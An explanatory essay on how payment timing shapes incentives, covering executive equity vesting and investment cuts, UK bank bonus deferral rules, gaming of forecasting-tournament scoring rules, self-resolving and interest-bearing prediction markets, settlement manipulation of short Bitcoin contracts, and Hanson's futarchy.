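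When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, annualized growth in investment (research and development plus net capital expenditure) was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets. This difference equals 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, and is about $1.8 million a year for the median company.

Cutting investment raises the quarter's earnings, but companies announce earnings only after the quarter ends. A chief executive who wants to sell sooner has to let investors know that good figures are coming. Edmans and colleagues found that in quarters with more vesting, analysts raised their earnings forecasts and companies issued positive earnings guidance more often, but not negative guidance. Share prices rose by an average of 2.5% around positive guidance. Chief executives sold an average of $958,000 in shares within 20 trading days of it, so the rise was worth about $24,000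 to each of them on average. That gain is small next to the investment cut, although guidance is only one way to raise the price.

The main rival explanation is efficient cost cutting. If chief executives tend to waste money on poor projects, caring about the share price may make them stop. They might then save money elsewhere too, but operating expenses and the cost of goods sold did not change relative to sales. Large investors have the most reason to look beyond quarterly earnings, and the cuts were concentrated in companies with few of them. Investment also partly recovered over the next three quarters, but a chief executive who had cancelled a bad project would have little reason to revive it.

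These tests are indirect, because the researchers could observe how much a company invested but not how good the projects were. The recovery also suggests that executives postponed some projects instead of abandoning them, which would do less damage.

Two other explanations for the link between vesting and investment cuts concern the vesting dates. Boards might schedule vesting for periods when they expect few investment opportunities. They are less likely to predict such periods years ahead, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only grants that were at least two years old, and the link remained. Alternatively, an investment cut could cause the vesting, because some contracts trigger vesting when earnings are good. The link also remained when the researchers excluded grants with such conditions.

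### Buybacks and acquisitions

A share buyback is easier to judge afterward than a decision not to build a factory, because if the shares then do badly, the company paid too much for them. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, therefore applied the same method to buybacks and acquisitions between 2006 and 2015, with about 94,000 company-quarters for each.

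Companies bought back shares in 37.5% of quarters and announced acquisitions in 15.8%. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity raised the probability of a buyback by 1.2 percentage points and the probability of an acquisition announcement by 0.6 points. The table shows how the same increase was related to annualized share returns relative to the market.

| Period | Returns around and after buybacks | Returns around and after acquisitions |
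|---|---|---|
| Two quarters around the event | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| First year afterwards | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Second year | −0.75% | −0.37% (not significant) |
| Third year | Not significant | −0.73% |
| Fourth year | Not significant | −0.62% |

In the version published in 2022, deals made when more equity is vesting are followed by weaker returns than deals made when less is vesting, for two to three years after buybacks and four years after acquisitions. This does not mean that the average buyback loses money.

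Later returns were worse after the extra buybacks. They should have been better if the companies had bought because their shares were cheap, which is a common defence of buybacks. The chief executives also tended to sell their own shares shortly after a buyback, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the shares were cheap. Edmans and colleagues suggest banning such sales for a short period after a buyback.

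Boards set vesting schedules years earlier, which makes it less likely that the buybacks happened because companies with few good projects had spare cash to return to shareholders. Controlling for investment also barely changed the relationship between vesting and buybacks, so buybacks seem to be a separate way to raise the share price and not just a use for the money saved by cutting investment.

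Returns over the four years after an acquisition also reflect many other decisions and events. But companies whose chief executives had more equity vesting also wrote down more goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets acquired. These write-downs suggest that some of the companies had overpaid for acquisitions.

The researchers give the example of Bazaarvoice, which bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the merger, and Bazaarvoice eventually had to sell PowerReviews. Its share price fell below $7. Executives had written internally that they wanted to eliminate their main competitor, so they probably knew that a lawsuit was likely. The case shows that an acquisition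 can raise the share price long enough for insiders to sell, though vesting may not have prompted this one.

In Stein's model, investors expect managers to inflate earnings, so they value the company correctly on average. The weak returns after these deals suggest that real investors did not fully allow for vesting. They may have overlooked it because reconstructing a vesting schedule from company filings takes a lot of work.

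### The timing of good news

An executive can also raise the share price without changing the business, by choosing when to announce good news. In *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018) examined 337,547 news items. They separated news whose timing the chief executive could probably control, such as product announcements and special dividends, from news with a fixed date, such as annual meetings.

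Chief executives sold shares in 57% of the months in which some of their stock vested. In months when vesting made a sale likely, companies released 20% more news whose timing they could choose. The increase came from positive items, and news with fixed dates did not increase. Companies also released less news in the months just before and after vesting, so executives appear to have moved announcements from those months into the vesting month.

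Here too, the vesting dates were set years earlier, which makes it unlikely that executives sell because of good news rather than release good news because they plan to sell.

One extra news item in a vesting month raised the share price by 0.40% over 16 days, but only 0.25% remained after 31 days. The median executive who sold after such an item did so within five days. A 0.40% rise adds about $21,000 to the average $5.26 million of equity that vests each year. Delaying news mainly costs people who made decisions without it, such as investors who sold their shares the month before. Edmans and colleagues do not claim that this is a major problem for shareholders as a whole.

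### An accounting change that ended vesting early

A change in US accounting rules let researchers observe what happened when vesting periods suddenly disappeared. The new standard, FAS 123-R, adopted in 2004, required companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the charge on those older options by letting them vest before the standard took effect. Ladika and Sautner's *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* studied 723 companies that did so. Their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%.

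Companies that chose early vesting may have differed from others in their investment plans. Fast-growing companies, for example, pay more in options and also invest more. The researchers therefore relied on differences in when the standard took effect. It applied from each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005, so companies whose year ended between June and December had to comply before those whose year ended between January and May. Most had chosen their year-end long before, so it was close to random which companies had a reason to accelerate vesting in 2005 and which could wait until 2006.

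Early vesting led the median company that adopted it to invest $14 million less. These companies then reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose briefly. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

The standard might have affected investment directly, because companies with late year-ends also had to start expensing new options sooner. But chief executives whose incentives shortened more made larger cuts, which fits the vesting explanation better. A 2014 draft also found no relationship between when companies' fiscal years ended and how much they invested before the standard existed.

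The size of the effect is less certain. The draft estimated that capital expenditure alone fell by $3 million, and its estimated fall in research spending was not statistically significant. The cuts occurred only in less competitive industries and mainly at companies that few analysts followed. The draft also reports that companies with early vesting did about 14% worse than the market over two years, after adjusting for risk. That figure is weaker evidence than the investment results because it compares companies that chose early vesting with the whole market.

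The estimates of how executives react also apply only to companies that were willing to accelerate vesting when the rules gave them a reason to.

### Votes for longer-term pay

If shorter horizons reduce investment, longer ones might increase it. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) examines 808 shareholder proposals at US companies between 1997 and 2012 that asked for more long-term executive pay. Companies that pass such proposals differ from those that reject them, so the study focuses on close votes, such as one in 2005 at the telecommunications company Lucent, where a proposal passed with 50.1%. Whether a proposal gets 50.1% or 49.9% is largely luck, and companies just above and just below the threshold did not differ significantly before the vote.

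Narrowly passing a proposal, rather than narrowly rejecting it, raised the company's value by 1.14% on the day of the vote. This estimate comes from a model of how returns varied with the result across all 808 votes. Simply comparing passed and rejected proposals gives 0.68% for the 152 votes within ten percentage points of the threshold, and 1.42% for the 65 votes within five points.

The effects on the business took longer to appear. Return on assets fell slightly in the year of the vote, though not significantly, and was 0.9 percentage points higher in the second to fourth years. Companies spent more on research and later produced more patents, including more in fields that were new to them. One would expect an initial cost followed by a later gain if executives had started to accept slower projects.

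This is evidence for long-term pay in general, not for longer vesting, because the proposals covered restricted shares, restricted options and plans that paid executives for reaching goals over several years. The proposals were not binding, although long-term pay rose after successful votes. A narrow win may also have made managers more attentive to shareholders in other ways, and the comparison cannot separate this from the effect of the change in pay. The results apply most directly to companies with activist shareholders, which Flammer and Bansal say include essentially all large listed US companies.

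### What happens when the longer wait ends

In 2018 the UK's Corporate Governance Code raised the minimum vesting period for executives' shares from three years to five, but a longer vesting period still ends on a particular date. A factory manager whose shares vest in year five can cut maintenance that year and sell the shares before the machines fail.

The vesting studies suggest that executives still react when their shares vest, even after waiting several years. In the news study, the average vesting period was three years and the longest was eight, yet announcements still clustered in the vesting month. In the investment study, the cuts remained when the researchers counted only grants that were at least two years old.

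A longer vesting period may still help. With the same yearly grants, an executive who waits five years for each one holds more unvested shares at any time than one who waits three, so she would lose more if the damage appeared soon. In the investment study, chief executives held an average of $5.7 million in unvested equity, about seven times the amount vesting in a typical quarter. Edmans and colleagues argue that these holdings limit how much value a rational executive would destroy. However, they found no significant relationship between the amount of unvested equity and investment, perhaps because some of that equity was due to vest soon.

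Both studies support the idea that when companies lengthen vesting, gaming moves to the new date. But neither compared the same companies before and after the change, so they do not show whether the amount of gaming stays the same.

### Staggered vesting, holding after departure and clawback

One remedy is for the board to release a grant in instalments instead of letting it all vest at once (cliff vesting). The executive then has less to gain from a high price on any one day, and she still holds her unvested shares.

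The benefit of staggering vesting depends on how the damage grows with the size of each cut in investment. The investment estimates assume that the response is proportional to the amount vesting, so four small instalments would lead to four small cuts that add up to one large one. But the small cuts are likely to do less harm in total, because an executive can make them by postponing her least valuable projects. If the damage grows with the square of the cut, one cut of 4 does 16 units of damage and four cuts of 1 do only 4. Staggering should also make it harder to time news, because an executive whose shares vest every month can't move announcements from months without vesting into months with it.

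Vesting in instalments doesn't help with damage that appears after an executive has left. To address that, the board would have to make her hold shares beyond her departure. In the investment study, fewer than 1% of grants vested only after retirement, and the researchers excluded them, so the study provides little evidence of how well this works.

Ordinary vesting conditions instead encourage executives to stay, since those who leave usually lose any unvested equity. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015) reports that when options vested early because of the accounting change, chief executives could leave with an additional $1.5 million in equity, and voluntary departures rose from 6% to 19%. *Do top executives behave myopically?* (Sautner, 2016) reports a smaller rise, from 6.9% to 11%. Either way, some executives who had cut investment could leave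 before the consequences appeared.

A board that wants an executive to bear those consequences has to let her keep her unvested shares when she leaves but make her wait for them. This gives her less reason to stay. It also removes the incentive Laux identified for her to chase quick results for fear of dismissal.

The third remedy is to take pay back. A company can cancel a deferred award before it vests, which UK regulators call malus, or claw back money it has already paid. Clawback gives the company more time to evaluate an executive's decisions without making her wait for her money. But she may have spent it by then, and the company has to establish that she was responsible for what went wrong. Cancelling an award is easier because the company still holds it.

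### The UK reform of October 2025

When UK regulators shortened the deferral of bankers' bonuses in October 2025, they had to decide how far these remedies could replace a long wait. Until then, banks had to spread part of certain senior managers' bonuses over at least seven years. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration Reform* (2025), published jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, cut this minimum to four years, the same as for other staff whose decisions can put a bank at risk. The regulators had first proposed five years for senior managers.

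Their main evidence was an internal analysis of the time between a decision and the discovery that it had gone wrong. In recent years, about 70% of bad outcomes had come to light within four years, but less than half within three. This was also why they did not go as low as three years, which one respondent to the consultation had proposed for everyone.

The regulators accepted that more problems might now emerge after the deferral period, but considered existing safeguards sufficient. Banks are expected to freeze all of a person's unvested awards during an investigation that could reduce her pay, and can cut awards from other years if the bonus in question has already vested. The regulators also pointed to longer clawback periods and to new rules that require banks to consider reducing the pay of managers above her.

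The regulators' other reasons had little to do with detecting bad decisions. A single period is simpler, and four years is closer to the rules in most other countries, which should help UK banks recruit. They also hoped that banks would pay more in bonuses and less in fixed salary, so that more of a banker's pay would depend on results.

The change is larger than the reduction from seven years to four suggests, because the regulators also let some deferred pay vest earlier and cut the share of large bonuses that banks must defer. All senior managers can now receive instalments of their deferred bonus from the first year, whereas some previously had to wait until year three. Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. Previously, the 60% rate applied to the whole of any bonus above £500,000.

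Under the old rules, a bank deferred £600,000 of a £1 million bonus and could pay it in five equal instalments from year three to year seven, an average wait of five years. It now has to defer only £468,000 and can pay it in four instalments from year one to year four, an average wait of two and a half years. Just after the third anniversary, £480,000 was still unvested under the old rules, compared with £117,000 now. Yet according to the regulators' own analysis, more than half of bad outcomes take longer than three years to emerge.

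The regulators' 70% figure covers only problems that have already been discovered, so it may understate how long discovery takes. It also counts outcomes without measuring their cost, and the 30% that surface later could include some of the most expensive. Under the theory of the optimal payment date, the large increase in discoveries between years three and four is a good reason to wait for the fourth year. Whether to wait longer depends on how quickly the remaining problems appear.

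Most of the twenty responses to the consultation supported shorter deferral. One respondent warned that shorter deferral should not encourage risk-taking at odds with a bank's long-term health. The regulators replied that four years is a minimum and that banks can keep longer periods if their risks justify it.

Banks may also apply the new periods to unvested bonuses from earlier years. At banks that do, bankers' shares will vest sooner than planned, much as options did at US companies in 2005. Researchers could use this to test whether bankers respond in the same way, but simply comparing banks that make the change with those that don't would be misleading, because banks can choose whether to make it.

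## Forecasting tournaments whose questions resolve late

A bank that defers a bonus for four years can expect most bad decisions to come to light in that time. Forecasting tournaments can take much longer to resolve, because some ask about pandemics or wars over the next century. Organisers want participants to report the probabilities they really believe. Standard scoring methods reward this once the outcome is known, but the incentive is weaker when questions resolve late, and forecasters can also game the methods that avoid the wait.

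### Why honesty pays on a single question

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports y, she expects a score of

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y²
= (y − p)² + p(1 − p)

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if an honest report always has a better expected score than any other. The Brier score, where lower is better, meets this definition. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports y, her expected score is (y − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when y = p. If she believes 70%, for example, she expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from reporting 90%.

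A long wait does not by itself remove a forecaster's incentive to be honest. Suppose the organisers pay her according to her score in 20 years and her yearly discount factor is 0.9. The payment is then worth only 12% as much to her as an immediate one, but the discount is the same whatever she reports, so honesty is still best. She has much less reason to research the question, however. Her incentive to be honest fails only if the length of the wait depends on the answer.

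### Questions that close early only on a "yes"

A question such as "Will the prime minister leave office within a year?" closes as soon as he leaves, but a "no" takes the whole year. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue a large technology company by 2025. He wrote that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, whereas a "no" would probably take years, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". (Foretell was the platform.)

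If a forecaster gives a distant "no" a weight of w relative to an early "yes", her best report is

p / (p + (1 − p)w)

With a true belief of 30% and a w of 0.5, she should report 46%.

In 2021, Good Judgment Open and several related platforms built such a weight into the score by averaging each day's Brier score over the days a question had been open. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question that stays open for a year, about an event that has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week and can't happen at any other time. The forecasts from the first two weeks determine the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. So w is 2/52, and a forecaster who believes 10% should report 74%.

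The distortion is smaller when the "yes" would come later. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through the period and no chance after that, the formula gives a report of 75%. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance after that, the formula gives 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% for this second case, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

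The remedy is to divide by the question's planned length instead of the time it was open. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whatever happens, and 10% is again the best report. But questions that close early carry less weight, which confused users of Metaculus, a platform that already scored this way in 2021.

On Good Judgment Open, forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started higher than simple models of his chances would suggest, which is what the faulty rule encourages. This is only one question, and Sempere and Lawsen doubt that the forecasters were exploiting the rule deliberately. The forecasters may have learned from their scores that high early forecasts do well. The company behind the platform told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the fault. It had raised the issue during an earlier tournament run by a US intelligence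 research agency, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company's in-house platform for top forecasters used a proper rule.

### Prizes for the top places

Most tournaments reward only the best-ranked forecasters, which gives forecasters a separate reason to misreport their beliefs. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%. They prove that no competition can make honesty strictly best if it picks the winner without any element of chance.

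Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results, said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Forecasters competing for rank prizes have the most to gain from distorting their forecasts when few questions have resolved. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament in which a perfect forecaster competed with 30 others on five questions. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she was honest, slightly more than the 10% expected from luck alone. Distorting two of her forecasts raised this to 17.3%, although that was the best result from many distortions they tried. Beyond about ten questions, she had much less to gain from distorting one forecast. Rank prizes are therefore a poor fit for tournaments about the distant future, which may have only a handful of resolved questions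 when the organisers award the prizes.

Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which better scores bring a higher chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half, plus half the amount by which her Brier score beats her rival's. In their example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she exaggerates to 95%. But the winner of a single lottery is almost random. If the organisers instead run one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most, the best forecaster becomes more likely to win as the number of questions grows. This version still needs many resolved questions, and the answer to one must reveal nothing about the others.

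### Short-run questions as a test of judgement

Organisers who cannot wait for distant outcomes can also ask forecasters about nearer ones, then give more weight to the long-run forecasts of those who score well. This assumes that skill at near-term questions carries over to long-run ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive".

One test of this assumption is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which gathered forecasts from 169 people, including experts on particular threats to humanity and "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on these questions barely correlated with people's estimates of long-term risks, and none of the correlations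 was statistically significant. The results therefore gave little reason to trust either the pessimists or the optimists more.

This is weak evidence that short-run skill is irrelevant, because the questions did not separate the participants well. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. But participants underestimated progress in artificial intelligence and overestimated progress in green technology. For example, superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. More questions will resolve in 2030.

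Even if short-run skill carried over to long-run questions, nobody would be scoring the long-run forecasts. A participant who wanted to alarm or reassure the public could earn credibility with careful short-run answers and then give whatever long-run figure suited her.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to think carefully about the long-run question itself. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and her prize depends on how close she comes, so the organisers can pay her as soon as the forecasts are in. If she expects the other team to work carefully and honestly, her best guess at their answer is her own careful estimate of the truth.

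The method can fail if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too in order to match her answer.

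Even hard-working forecasters may have reason to misreport. If a forecaster thinks the other team is too optimistic, she does best by copying its optimism. Karger and colleagues respond that people with strong records are unlikely to share a known bias. This is harder to establish for questions about the next century, because nobody has a record on such questions.

A forecaster who is rewarded for predicting another team's forecast has an incentive to ignore evidence that the other team won't find. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 60%. Large teams therefore help least with rare knowledge, where one expert could add most.

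Finally, two friends on different teams can agree on their answers in advance. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous or by comparing each forecaster with several other teams.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly offered each person one of three kinds of $100 prize. The first went to the forecasters closest to the true outcomes, the second to those closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and the third to people drawn at random.

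The table shows the median error relative to the average of the random-prize group, in standard deviations. More negative values mean greater accuracy.

| Basis of the prize | Central forecast | Whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Panel's forecast | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the central forecasts, the first two groups did equally well, and both beat the third. When the researchers scored the whole range of outcomes that people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against the facts (p = 0.03). The experiment suggests that people work about as hard to match a respected panel as to match reality. It provides little evidence about gaming, since the participants had no obvious way to collude with the panel and the questions covered less than a month.

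In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, with and without various policies. A question about what would have happened under a different policy never resolves, which is also a problem for markets used to choose policies. The forecasts converged, but the prizes rewarded agreement, so the convergence alone is not evidence of accuracy. Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting ranking of policies holds up in hindsight.

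### Markets that settle on their own final forecast

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast of its probability. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a version that never needs the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and report their own.
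2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability α.
3. When it closes, the last k traders receive a flat fee.
4. Each earlier trader receives a payment based on how much her report improved on the previous one, judged against the final report.

The final trader has seen every earlier forecast, so her report stands in for the truth. To judge a report q against a final report r, the market uses

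r·log(q) + (1 − r)·log(1 − q)

which is highest when q = r. If the organisers want about 20 scored traders and set k to 10, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives an α of 1/30.

A trader can exploit this scheme by influencing the final report. Suppose the market stands at 50%, and a trader's private information will move her estimate to either 49% or 99%. It moves to 49%. The next and last trader knows almost nothing. If she honestly reports 49%, the last trader reports about the same, and she scores −0.693. If she reports 99%, the last trader believes her and reports about 99% too, and she scores about −0.055. She gains by lying because the formula scores confident agreement higher than uncertain agreement. The factory manager did something similar when she commissioned a flattering report to raise the engineer's valuation.

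The flat fee for the last k traders addresses this because every scored trader is then followed by at least k people with their own information. Their evidence dilutes the lie, and the most that the lie can change the final report shrinks exponentially as k grows. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each trader's best strategy if she expects the others to be honest. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything beyond the flat fee, because the forecast hasn't improved.

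The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, share the same prior beliefs, and have pieces of evidence that are independent of each other given the truth. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets cannot be truthful without the shared prior. A shared prior is a demanding condition for questions about the distant future, where people often disagree because they start from different assumptions.

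Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which got 75% of the results right. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had believed they were betting on the actual results, so the market didn't test how people behave when they know that only the final price counts.

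*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets. The effects had partly faded after 60 days but were still detectable. In an ordinary market, a trader who holds a contract bought at a false price loses money when the outcome is known. If the final price determined the payout instead, a push that lasted until closing could pay for itself. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate, but obscure long-run questions are likely to lack all three.

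### The cost of tying up money

Markets that do wait for the facts have to persuade traders to leave their money in place. Suppose everyone well informed knows that an event will not happen, yet the market prices it at 10%. A trader can pay $0.90 for a "no" contract that is certain to pay $1. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the trade is worth making only if

0.90 × 1.05^t < 1

which means that the contract has to resolve within about 2.2 years. If it takes longer, she does better to leave the false price alone.

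The table shows the longest wait for which correcting a false price is still worthwhile. The last column assumes that the exchange pays 3.5% a year on the value of her contracts and that she uses the interest to buy more of them at the same price.

| Price of an event that will not happen | Longest wait without interest | Longest wait with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 years | 3.6 years |
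| 10% | 2.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 4.6 years | 15.5 years |
| 30% | 7.3 years | 24.8 years |

If the wait is long enough, trade stops. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a certain dollar in 14.2 years is worth 50 cents today. If a question resolves later than that, even two people who are sure of opposite answers won't bet against each other, because their stakes must add up to $1 and each would pay less than 50 cents.

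*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) shows how this cost can bias prices when traders are uncertain. Suppose the price of "yes" is 0.80 and the wait makes a future dollar worth 1/1.1 of a dollar today. Buying "yes" is then worthwhile only for traders who believe the probability is above 88%, and buying "no" only for those who believe it is below 78%. The price is closer to the lower limit, so more potential buyers of "yes" than of "no" are likely to stay away, which lowers the price towards 50%. The same effect raises low prices towards 50%.

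Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades from 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade and found that prices were too close to 50%. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained before a market resolved.

The return traders forgo by waiting probably explains only part of the bias. The markets lasted 205 days on average, over which a 5% yearly return comes to less than 3%. At a price of 0.80, that would deter only buyers who believed the probability was below about 82%. The bias was also much larger in political markets than in the rest, even though sports markets lasted almost as long. Events priced at 80% happened 92.8% of the time in political markets, while prices in the other markets were only slightly off. Page and Clemen suggest that political markets may attract more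 people who trade to influence the price.

Some exchanges now pay traders interest while they wait for questions to resolve. In October 2024, Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on cash and open positions, as it announced in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. By March 2026 it paid a variable rate of 3.50%. Its competitor Polymarket introduced interest in September 2025, and in July 2026 Interactive Brokers was offering 3.13% on the market value of forecast contracts.

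Too few long-running markets have resolved since then to show whether prices have improved. Maresca therefore simulated trading with language models as the traders in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026). He gave them the same information whether the market lasted four days or two years, so that only the wait differed. The longer wait increased the pricing error by 0.72 percentage points, compared with the roughly 6 points that earlier theory implied. Paying interest on traders' positions removed about 83% of that increase. It also raised the share of wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

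The error may be small because the simulated traders were language models, which other research has found price assets more rationally than people do. Interest also doesn't fully compensate a real trader. The exchange pays it on the current value of her contracts, so she earns less if the price moves against her, and she may be able to earn more than a savings account pays by investing the money elsewhere.

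### Outcomes that traders can move

Very short windows avoid the drawbacks of waiting, but they can make the outcome itself easy to change. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a quarterly results call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words would come up during the call, in a market that Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts at $84,000. Reading the list took Armstrong a few seconds and settled the bets on those words. He told listeners that he had been following the market, DL News reports.

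Traders can also move an outcome without holding any special position. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A trader who has bet on a rise can buy Bitcoin just before the close to push the price above its starting level. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each close. This increase was concentrated in periods when the bet was nearly even. About a quarter of the price movement in those periods reversed within ten seconds, whereas trades based on real news would have had a lasting effect.

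Dai and colleagues then classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. When the market gave one side a 90% to 100% chance just before the close, that side lost 1% of the time in normal periods, but 34% of the time in manipulated periods when the late trading went against it. Part of this difference arises because large trades move the price whatever their motive. Dai and colleagues also identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods over two months and broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The accounts were chosen partly because they had made money in those periods, so their profits are weaker evidence of manipulation than the timing of the trades and the reversals.

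A longer window seems to have protected Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, which settled by the same rule. Trading imbalances before its close rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. Over fifteen minutes, the price has more time to move so far that a last-second push can't change the outcome. But if the price moves at random, tripling the period makes a close finish only about 42% rarer, so this may not be the whole explanation. Traders may also have had less money at stake in the longer contract.

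Polymarket later changed how it measured the price instead of lengthening the contract. From 14 August 2026, it settled the five-minute contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds had a sixth of its former effect. The unusual trading largely disappeared. The accounts that Dai and colleagues identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the first rule change and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat even without the change, because the researchers had selected accounts with unusually high profits in the first period.

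Averaging a price over time makes it harder to manipulate, because a manipulator has to hold the price up for longer. This doesn't help with a bet on whether somebody will say a word, since the speaker only has to say it once. A longer window would make such a bet easier to manipulate, because the speaker would have more chances to say it.

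## Decision markets that bet on future welfare

If a government chose its policies by market prices, people might be willing to lose a bet to get a policy adopted, unlike the traders who pushed the Bitcoin price just before the close to win one. The economist Robin Hanson proposes such a government, which he calls futarchy, in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000). Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation. Traders would bet on how high the measure would be with and without each proposed policy, and a policy would become law once the market prices clearly favoured it.

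Hanson argues that democracies often adopt policies that experts know are harmful, and that betting markets are good at gathering scattered information. He also assumes that people can tell after the fact whether a nation has done well. He presents futarchy as an engineering concept that deserves small trials, first in companies and later in government agencies.

### Bets that settle and bets that don't

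Futarchy relies on decision markets, whose prices estimate an outcome under each available choice. Suppose government agencies measure welfare, W, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one market, people trade an asset that will pay $W, but the exchange cancels every trade if the government rejects a proposed policy. Traders need to consider only what happens if the policy is adopted, so the price estimates welfare under the policy. In a second market, the exchange cancels every trade if the government adopts the policy, so the price estimates welfare without it.

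Suppose both prices are 0.50, and a trader expects welfare of 0.39 under the policy, so she sells the first asset. If the government adopts the policy and the agencies eventually measure 0.39, she makes 11 cents per asset. If the government rejects the policy, she makes nothing.

A trader who exposes a bad policy therefore loses her reward if her selling lowers the price enough to stop the policy. Hanson considers the reverse case of a trader who supports a good proposal that never passes. He answers that every proposal has some chance of passing, and that the trader's insight may also help her bet on policies that the government adopts.

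### How far ahead welfare counts

Hanson's simplest measure of welfare is an average of the square root of gross domestic product (GDP) over all future years, discounted at a few percent a year. Legislators could add lifespan, leisure or environmental quality.

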